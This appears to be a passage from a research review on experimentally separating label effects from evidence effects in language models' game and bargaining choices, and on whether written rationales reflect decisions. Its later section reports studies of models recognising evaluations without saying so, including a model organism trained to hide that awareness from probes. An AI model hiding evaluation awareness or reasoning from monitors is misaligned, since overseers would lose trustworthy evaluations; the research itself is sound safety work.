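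The study doesn't establish whether the explanations hid the badges' influence. Its two measures compare the explanations' wording, and neither counts how often a judge mentioned the badge. One measure scores an explanation as 1 if it is closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the opposite one. In cases where the verdict didn't change, the highest average for any judge was about 0.43, so even that judge's explanations were closer to the favoured label less than half the time.

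Unlike strategic play, judging summaries involves no payoffs to compare and no opponent to predict, so these results don't show how often a badge would change a bid or an offer.

### The case that the rationale is the decision

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's written rationale "is the decision-making process made visible", which is the opposite of the view in most of this work. They collected almost 32,000 rationales from seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between language models and classic programs. The models were from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and have since been superseded.

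Part of their argument rests on how language models generate text. The prompt asked for reasons and then a move, and a model generates each word from all the words before it. The stated reasons can therefore affect the choice, unlike a judge's explanation after the verdict.

They also found one revealing mistake. In a tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2.2% of the time. In one of these rare cases, it wrote that the match would last four rounds on average, and cooperated to build trust. The correct average is 1/0.75, or about 1.33 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points, mutual defection paid 1, and a lone defector got 5. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, the expected totals are:

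| Average length | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds | 12 | 8 |
| 1.33 rounds | 4 | 5.33 |

Gemini's choice made sense for the length it had written down, but not for the real one. We would expect this if the rationale had shaped the choice. But Gemini could also have been inclined to cooperate already and then written down a length that supported cooperation. One example can't show which explanation is right.

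The statistical evidence has the same problem. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model inventing reasons after the fact would have no reason to change its style of reasoning in response to events. They report that the share of Gemini's rationales discussing its opponent's thinking "dropped precipitously" after a defection, from 78.5% to 70.2%. But a model inventing reasons could easily show the same drop, since "they defected, so I will too" justifies retaliating without discussing what the opponent is thinking.

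OpenAI's model retaliated against 76.2% of defections when its rationale discussed the opponent's thinking, and never when it didn't. But retaliation is hard to justify without mentioning what the opponent did, and one of the two models that classified the rationales counted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves as discussion of the opponent's thinking. Retaliation would therefore be correlated with such discussion even if the model had settled on its move before writing anything.

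In general, an opponent's defection can affect both the choice and the rationale. Rationales that vary with events are therefore consistent with both views.

The tournaments give better evidence on whether the rationales named factors that mattered. Both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini discussed the chance that the match would end. These are the rates at which they cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation:

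| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 25% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| 75% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The set of surviving opponents also varied between tournaments, but Gemini's choices clearly changed in the direction its stated concern would suggest, while GPT-4o mini's did not. In one rationale, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of ending but apparently gave it no weight, and cooperated because this "could foster trust".

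Gemini's rationales could therefore be accurate in saying that the chance of the game ending influenced its move, even if the model had settled on that move before it began to write. Payne and Alloui-Cros make the stronger claim that the model decides by writing the rationale. That is less safe to assume of newer models. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, published in December, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working. Strong students take about 40 minutes to solve these problems.

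### Editing the rationale

Testing the stronger claim requires changing only the rationale. For example, an experimenter could replace "four rounds" with "1.33 rounds" in Gemini's rationale, adjust the sentences that depend on that number, and have the model choose again. If the choice stays the same, the calculation probably didn't determine it.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) show why a test that cuts a model's reasoning short needs a control. They had Qwen3 8B read group conversations and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The first result alone therefore doesn't establish that the reasoning mattered.

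Disrupting the format made the model behave more as it did without reasoning, when it spoke almost every time. To isolate the effect of the content, Mendi and Bent compared the shortened reasoning with the neutral filler. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those made with the full reasoning, and this effect was modest but statistically reliable.

They also trained linear probes to predict the decision from the model's hidden state, measuring accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the model reasoned, the probes scored 0.66, little better than a predictor that saw only the text (0.63). After it reasoned, they scored 0.98. For a version trained to answer directly, the probes scored 0.997 before it wrote anything. The reasoning model does not seem to have settled on a decision before it started writing, which supports Payne and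 Alloui-Cros's view for this model and task.

Asking a model for reasons can also change the decision they are supposed to explain. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3 8B spoke in 98.9% of cases where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it did so in 23.2%, but it also missed 57.9% of the cases where it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. A rationale the model gives when reasoning is therefore poor evidence of why it acts as it does without reasoning.

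An edit to a model's stated reasoning is most informative when the experimenter can predict the new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used puzzles in which a model had to follow a chain of two to six invented facts. They changed one intermediate result in the reasoning and checked whether the final answer became the one that followed from the change. A model merely confused by the edit would be unlikely to give that answer.

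With Qwen3 4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. The researchers then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's hidden state at the same step with one from a run containing the changed fact. This worked 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they replaced the state at a random place. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model depends on its stated steps. Some of the gap may come from the replacement method, though, since replacing the hidden state for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

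The smaller Qwen3 1.7B depended less on its stated steps as the puzzles got longer. Hidden-state replacement succeeded 68% of the time on two-step puzzles and 30% of the time on six-step puzzles.

These tasks have no opponents. In a game, an experimenter could change the model's stated prediction from "the opponent will play A" to "the opponent will play B" and check whether the model switches to the best reply to B. The stated prediction may be less accurate than the model's internal estimate, as the previous section showed, but the test would still show whether the model acts on what it writes.

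A rationale can control the choice and still omit the influence of a label. In the camera sale, the words "loyal customer" might lead the model to write that $240 is a good price, and that sentence might then lead it to accept. Editing the sentence would change the sale, so the rationale would pass a test of whether it affects the choice. Only removing the label or giving it to the other buyer would show that the label had prompted the reasoning and that the rationale had left it out.

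## Tests that tell label-following from evidence-following

A test of both invariance and sensitivity has to vary labels and evidence separately. The clearest recent example comes from classification, where there is no opponent and every question has a correct answer.

### Names against definitions

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested small models that don't write text. The user supplies a question and several options, each with a short name and a definition, and the model returns a probability for each option. For example, a user might define "escalate" as the right option when a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund. The definition is the evidence, because it contains the rule for the correct answer.

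The researchers used two sets of tasks. In three standard tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive, the usual names already reveal what the options mean. In a set of artificial support tickets called PolicyBench, only the definitions contain the rule. The table shows the accuracy of two models, one from the LAYA family and one called VON:

| Condition | Option names | Definitions | LAYA, standard tasks | LAYA, tickets | VON, standard tasks | VON, tickets |
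|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | usual | correct | 84.9% | 74.2% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Arbitrary | A, B | correct | 79.7% | 89.3% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Misleading | another option's | correct | 13.6% | 83.6% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Label only | usual | removed | 85.6% | 56.9% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Neither | A, B | removed | 56.9% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 50.0% |

On the standard tasks, deleting every definition left LAYA's accuracy about the same (0.8559 against 0.8487). LAYA may still have used the definitions when it had them, because the names carried the same information and either could have been enough. In the misleading condition, each option had a correct definition but another option's name. Accuracy fell to 0.136, so LAYA was mostly following the names.

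Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that a request is arguably unclear when its names and definitions conflict, so they rely mainly on comparing the usual names with A and B, where nothing conflicts. Switching to A and B raised LAYA's accuracy by 15 percentage points on the tickets but lowered it by 5 points on the standard tasks, where the usual names were helpful. On the tickets, LAYA also did better with misleading names than with the usual ones, so the names interfered with its decisions in a less predictable way than if it had simply followed them.

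The difference between LAYA and VON came from one line of code. LAYA's software writes each option into the model's input as a name followed by a definition, while VON's writes only the definition. When the researchers removed the names from LAYA's input without retraining the model, its accuracy became identical under usual, arbitrary and misleading names. When they added the names to VON's input, also without retraining, its accuracy on the standard tasks with misleading names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

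VON was invariant to the names because it never received them, not because it had learned to ignore them. A company could protect a negotiating agent the same way, by deleting descriptions of the other side from its prompt, but the agent would also lose any real information they contained.

### The two-call test

Azizi and colleagues turn this into a test in which the user asks a model the same question twice, changing only the option names, and compares the probabilities it gives each definition. If the probabilities differ, the names are affecting the decision. The user doesn't need the correct answers or access to the model's weights. With VON, the probability of one sample option stayed at 91.41% under five sets of names.

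A difference between the two calls shows that names influence the model's answers, but not that the influence is harmful. Identical results are also weak evidence if the model can't do the task, since it may give the same answer to everything. The model's stated confidence can't replace the test either. With the usual names, a randomly chosen correct answer from LAYA had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time. With misleading names, this happened only 24% of the time, so LAYA tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

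The test works in two calls because these models return exact probabilities. A chatbot playing a game usually returns a single move. If it chooses between two moves with equal probability, two runs of the same prompt will differ half the time. An experimenter testing a chatbot therefore has to repeat each call many times and compare how often each move appears.

### A bargaining game with two factors

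Suppose a model is selling a machine that cost it $50, and its only goal is to maximize profit on this sale. It makes one final offer of either $90 or $70. According to the prompt, the buyer will certainly accept $70, and the buyer's record is a fair guide to the chance *q* of accepting $90. Asking $90 has an expected profit of $40*q*, and asking $70 earns $20, so $90 is better when *q* is above 1/2.

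The experimenter varies two things independently:

- **The record (evidence):** the buyer accepted $90 in either eight or two of ten earlier sales. With eight, asking $90 is worth $32 and asking $70 is worth $20. With two, asking $90 is worth only $8.
- **The description (label):** the prompt calls the buyer either "easy-going" or "hard-nosed", and explains that a coin toss decided which.

This gives four versions of the prompt, or cells. The experiment with renamed actions and changed payoffs used the same four-cell layout. These are invented rates at which a model might ask for $90:

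| | Accepted $90 in 8 of 10 | Accepted $90 in 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **"Easy-going"** | 80% | 60% |
| **"Hard-nosed"** | 70% | 10% |

From these invented rates, the experimenter can calculate three effects in percentage points:

- label effect: [(80 − 70) + (60 − 10)] / 2 = 30
- evidence effect: [(80 − 60) + (70 − 10)] / 2 = 40
- interaction: (80 − 60) − (70 − 10) = −40

The two averages suggest that the model uses both the record and the description. The interaction shows that how much it uses the record depends heavily on the description. A bad record lowers the rate by 60 points for a "hard-nosed" buyer but by only 20 for an "easy-going" one.

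A model that used only the record would ask for $90 every time in the left column and never in the right, so its evidence effect would be 100 and its label effect zero. A model that always asked for $90 would also have a label effect of zero, and a perfect robustness score, but its evidence effect would be zero.

The design also shows how the label affects the model's losses. A wrong price loses $12 on average. When the buyer has accepted $90 only twice, the model sets the wrong price in 60% of sales if the buyer is labeled "easy-going" and in 10% if the buyer is labeled "hard-nosed", for average losses of $7.20 and $1.20 a sale.

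The experimenter could measure how much evidence outweighs the label by varying the record from zero to ten acceptances. If the model usually asks for $90 when an "easy-going" buyer has at least four acceptances and when a "hard-nosed" buyer has at least seven, then changing the label from "hard-nosed" to "easy-going" has the same effect as adding three acceptances.

### How many runs are enough

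To compare two cells, the experimenter needs enough runs to tell a real difference from chance. With rates near 50%, a 10-point difference requires

*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 390 runs per cell

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many runs as detecting a 10-point one.

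About 195 runs in each of the four cells would be enough to detect an average label effect of 10 points, because the average combines two comparisons. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 780 runs per cell, because the interaction is the difference between those two comparisons, each with its own noise.

Many experiments are much smaller. Liang and Xu ran each condition of their main supply-contract experiment 15 times per model. That can be enough for averages over thousands of negotiations, but when comparing one model's yes-or-no choices between two conditions, 15 runs of each would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of roughly 45 percentage points or more.

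The calculation assumes that runs are independent. If a model gives the same answer every time at a temperature of zero, 390 repetitions contain no more information than one. Even 390 varied answers to one prompt are weak evidence of how the model would respond to other wordings. The experimenter should therefore spread the runs over many versions of the game, with different products, prices and sentence structures, and treat the runs from each version as a group when calculating the uncertainty.

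### Showing that a label makes no difference

Suppose the experimenter runs two cells 50 times each, and the model asks for $90 in 26 runs with one description and 22 with the other. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 28. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to establish invariance, because the data are also compatible with a label effect of about 28 points.

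An experimenter can use an equivalence test to check whether any difference between two conditions is too small to matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains this test for comparisons of training methods. Before the experiment, the experimenter sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference at least that large in either direction. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

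For a margin of 10 points and rates near 50%, their formula gives

*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 429 runs per cell

If the experimenter then observed a difference of 2 points, the 90% interval would run from about −4 to 8. They could conclude that any label effect was probably smaller than 10 points, but not that it was zero. In the bargaining game, a 10-point shift towards the wrong price costs $1.20 a sale, so a company could choose the margin by deciding how much it can afford to lose on each sale.

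With 429 runs per cell, the experimenter has an 80% chance of success if the true effect is exactly zero. If the true effect is 5 points, the same chance requires about 1,240 runs per cell. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a formula that would require only about 310 runs per cell when the true effect is zero. But that formula accounts for failure on only one side of the margin, so the real chance of success would be about 60%.

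A difference can be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin for equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how 12 models performed on English and Korean puzzles, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. For four of them, a more sensitive test found a significant difference of at most 4.8 points.

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, used an equivalence test on over 1,000 negotiations. One agent held $100 and had instructions to keep as much as possible, while another tried to raise money for either one identifiable person or a group in a crisis. The researchers first checked that this framing changed the fundraisers' messages, because otherwise a lack of effect could have meant that the holders never saw a difference. Fundraisers named a central person in 80% of messages about an individual and 44% of messages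 about a group.

Holders gave away 19.8% of the money for an individual and 22.0% for a group. The equivalence test ruled out an effect of more than about $6.50, but not one of about $5. Whether the framings count as equivalent therefore depends on the margin, so the experimenter needs to fix it before seeing the data.

Sadab and colleagues also checked whether an average near zero hid opposite effects in different fundraisers. The effects varied about as much as they would by chance. This kind of check matters because an average can hide differences. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a model and a compressed version of it had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these the two got different questions right.

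An experimenter can find such reversals by playing each generated game twice, once with each label, and counting how often the choice changes. Pairing can also reduce the number of runs needed. If 10% of choices change, about half in each direction, the 10-point equivalence test needs only about 86 pairs. If the model chooses at random, half of its choices change and pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs.

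### Whether the model can do the task

A model that can't play the game may show no measurable label effect. In the ticket tasks, where guessing would score 50%, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right about 50% of the time with the usual names and 51% with A and B. Azizi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ability, not resistance to labels.

The experimenter should therefore include games that any competent player would get right. Cobben and colleagues did so with 28 "No Conflict" stories, in which both players want the same outcome. Thirteen of their 15 models chose that outcome every time, and the other two chose it 96% of the time. The models' results in the harder games therefore probably didn't come from misunderstanding the format. But this doesn't show that the models could work out the best action when the players' interests conflict.

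In the bargaining game, the check could leave out the description and use records of ten acceptances out of ten and none out of ten. A model that always asks for $90 would fail. If a model passes this check but makes mistakes when the records show eight or two acceptances out of ten, the experimenter could ask it to calculate the two expected profits to see whether arithmetic was the problem.

A model can give the same answers when the options are renamed and still ignore other parts of the prompt. VON gave the same answers whatever the options were called, but it also returned almost the same probability when the researchers put "Is it false that" in front of a yes-or-no question, so its accuracy fell from 74% to 26%.

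### Swapping names and order

Models can favour a particular letter or position, so the experimenter should swap the options' letters and positions across runs. Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in 180 games where two players had to choose the same one. Success fell from 85% by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

Choosing the first option can be reasonable in such a game, because players who see the same list can use its order to coordinate. Shuffling removes that shared cue, so the fall shows how much the models relied on order, but not that they were wrong to do so.

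Swapping prevents a preference for A from biasing the comparison between records, but does not remove it. A model that always chooses A will ask for $90 in half of the runs, which looks like indecision between the prices. The experimenter therefore needs to report the results for each name and position as well as the average.

The options should also have descriptions of similar length and detail. In an early version of PolicyBench, one option had a full definition and the other said only that none of the above applied. Swapping A and B changed LAYA's accuracy by 6.6 points, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers gave both options full definitions. LAYA had therefore been favouring the more specific text rather than a particular letter or position.

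### Placebo labels

The coin toss in the prompt makes the description a placebo label, like the random badges in the study of models that judged summaries. If the model still asks "easy-going" buyers for a higher price, information in the description can't justify the difference.

The model may misunderstand the statement about the coin toss or fail to connect it with the choice. The experimenter can test its understanding by asking, in a separate conversation, whether the description gives any information about the buyer. A correct answer shows that the model can understand the statement, but not that it used the statement when setting the price. Even an explicit warning may have little effect. When Azizi and colleagues told LAYA that the option names were arbitrary, its accuracy on the tickets rose by only 1.4 points, whereas changing the names raised it by 15.

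A coin toss in the prompt is also unusual and may make the model more careful. To see how the model treats descriptions in ordinary use, the experimenter can run the four cells again without mentioning the toss. A larger label effect in those runs could come from less care or from a reasonable belief that the description is informative.

### Supplying the right beliefs

The experimenter can also hold the model's beliefs constant, as Ernst Fehr suggested for the "Community Game" experiment. The prompt would state that the buyer will accept $90 with probability 0.2, however the buyer is described, so a different belief couldn't justify any remaining label effect. TERMS-Bench used the same idea when it gave models the opponent's hidden type.

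Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, supplied even more information. They had models play card games against computer programs, with and without the program's full strategy in the prompt. In five games for which they could calculate the best reply, they scored play from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best):

| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
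| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude could use the opponent's strategy when they knew it, so their earlier losses came from not knowing it. Llama's average didn't improve, which suggests that its main problem was choosing a good reply. But Llama's scores are imprecise, and it may have gained a little across all 20 games.

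Supplying beliefs tests only how a model uses them. A model that plays well when told that *q* is 0.2 might still misread the record when it has to estimate *q* itself. The number may also prompt a calculation that the model would otherwise have skipped. Comparing the model's choices when it is given only the record, only the probability, or both would help show where the mistakes begin.

### New games

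A model may have learned the standard answer to a famous game without being able to work it out. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3.5 9B solved familiar textbook games perfectly. On new payoff tables without names, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. All the new games were zero-sum, meaning one player's gain was the other's loss.

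These games were also harder for reasons unrelated to names. If payoffs are random, about two thirds of two-action zero-sum games have an equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action, but only about 4% of five-action games do. In the others, the model has to find the right probability for each action. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, though, because choosing the action with the best worst case succeeded in 72% of the two-action games.

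An experimenter can measure how much a model relies on a game's name by removing the name from a textbook game while keeping its payoffs, and then by giving the same name to a game with different payoffs. A model that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma should switch to cooperating when the game keeps that name but its payoffs make cooperation the dominant strategy.

*GENSTRAT* uses new games on a larger scale. Its software creates card games, each with its own rules for betting, exchanging cards and looking at an opponent's hand. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches in 50 of these games between April and September 2026. Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate an equilibrium for 27 of the games. They tested ten models against equilibrium play. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

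The games didn't exist when the strongest models were trained, so those models can't have memorised solutions to them. They may still have applied general knowledge of poker, which the researchers consider part of the skill they want to measure. The experiment didn't vary the labels, and its rulebooks use familiar words such as "bluff" and "hold". An experimenter could test for label effects by giving models two rulebooks for each new game, with different names for the same actions.

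Payne and Alloui-Cros similarly argue that models couldn't have memorised how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against unfamiliar opponents. Unfamiliar opponents do rule out memorised sequences of moves, but a model could still apply a well-known strategy, such as copying the opponent's last move, without working out why it suits the payoffs.

### Whether the model recognises a test

A model may take more care when it recognises an experiment. Extra care applied equally in all four cells won't create a label effect, but it could hide one that would appear in real use.

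Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test and found them in an average of 0.34% of cases. This is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

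Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The best questions for one model could do barely better than chance for another, so the researchers chose a separate set for each. An experimenter could apply the same method to transcripts of the bargaining game, and separately ask which well-known game the prompt resembles to check whether the model recognizes a textbook problem.

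Both methods measure what a model can recognise when asked, not what it was considering while it played. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Examining the model's internal state doesn't yet solve this problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5 27B to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried, including linear probes, could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal state.

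Researchers can run the four cells in settings that differ in how much they resemble a test. One prompt could present a bare game, another could place the same sale among a purchasing agent's ordinary emails, and a third could say that the task is an evaluation. A label effect that appears only among the emails would suggest that the bare game masks it, although the extra text could also have distracted the model. Similar results in all three settings would suggest that the resemblance to a test doesn't matter, but the model might recognise all three as tests.

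### What choices can establish about reasons

As in the camera sale, the four cells can show that a model's explanations leave out a label that affected its choice. The rest of the explanation may still be true. A seller influenced by the word "easy-going" may also have used the record in the way it describes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that whether a model mentions a hint can be a misleading measure of faithfulness.

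The experimenter therefore also needs to check the reasons the model does give. *Position* (2026) describes a method for changing the factors that the model called decisive in its written reasoning, then checking whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If the seller writes that it asked for $90 because the buyer had accepted that price eight times, it should ask for $70 when the buyer has accepted $90 only twice. If it still asks for $90, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

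A model passes both checks if changing the record changes its choice and changing the description doesn't. This is good evidence, at least in the games tested, that its explanation named a factor that mattered and was right to leave out the description. The explanation may still be incomplete, because the choice could also depend on something the experimenter never varied, such as the product or the buyer's name.

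Choices also can't establish that the model followed the steps it wrote down. One seller might count all ten earlier sales, and another might look only at the most recent. If every buyer with eight acceptances accepted in the most recent sale and every buyer with two refused, both sellers would make the same choices and could give the same explanation. The experimenter could tell the two apart by adding a buyer who accepted eight times but refused in the most recent sale. Some other process could still produce the same choices, however many such cases the experimenter adds.
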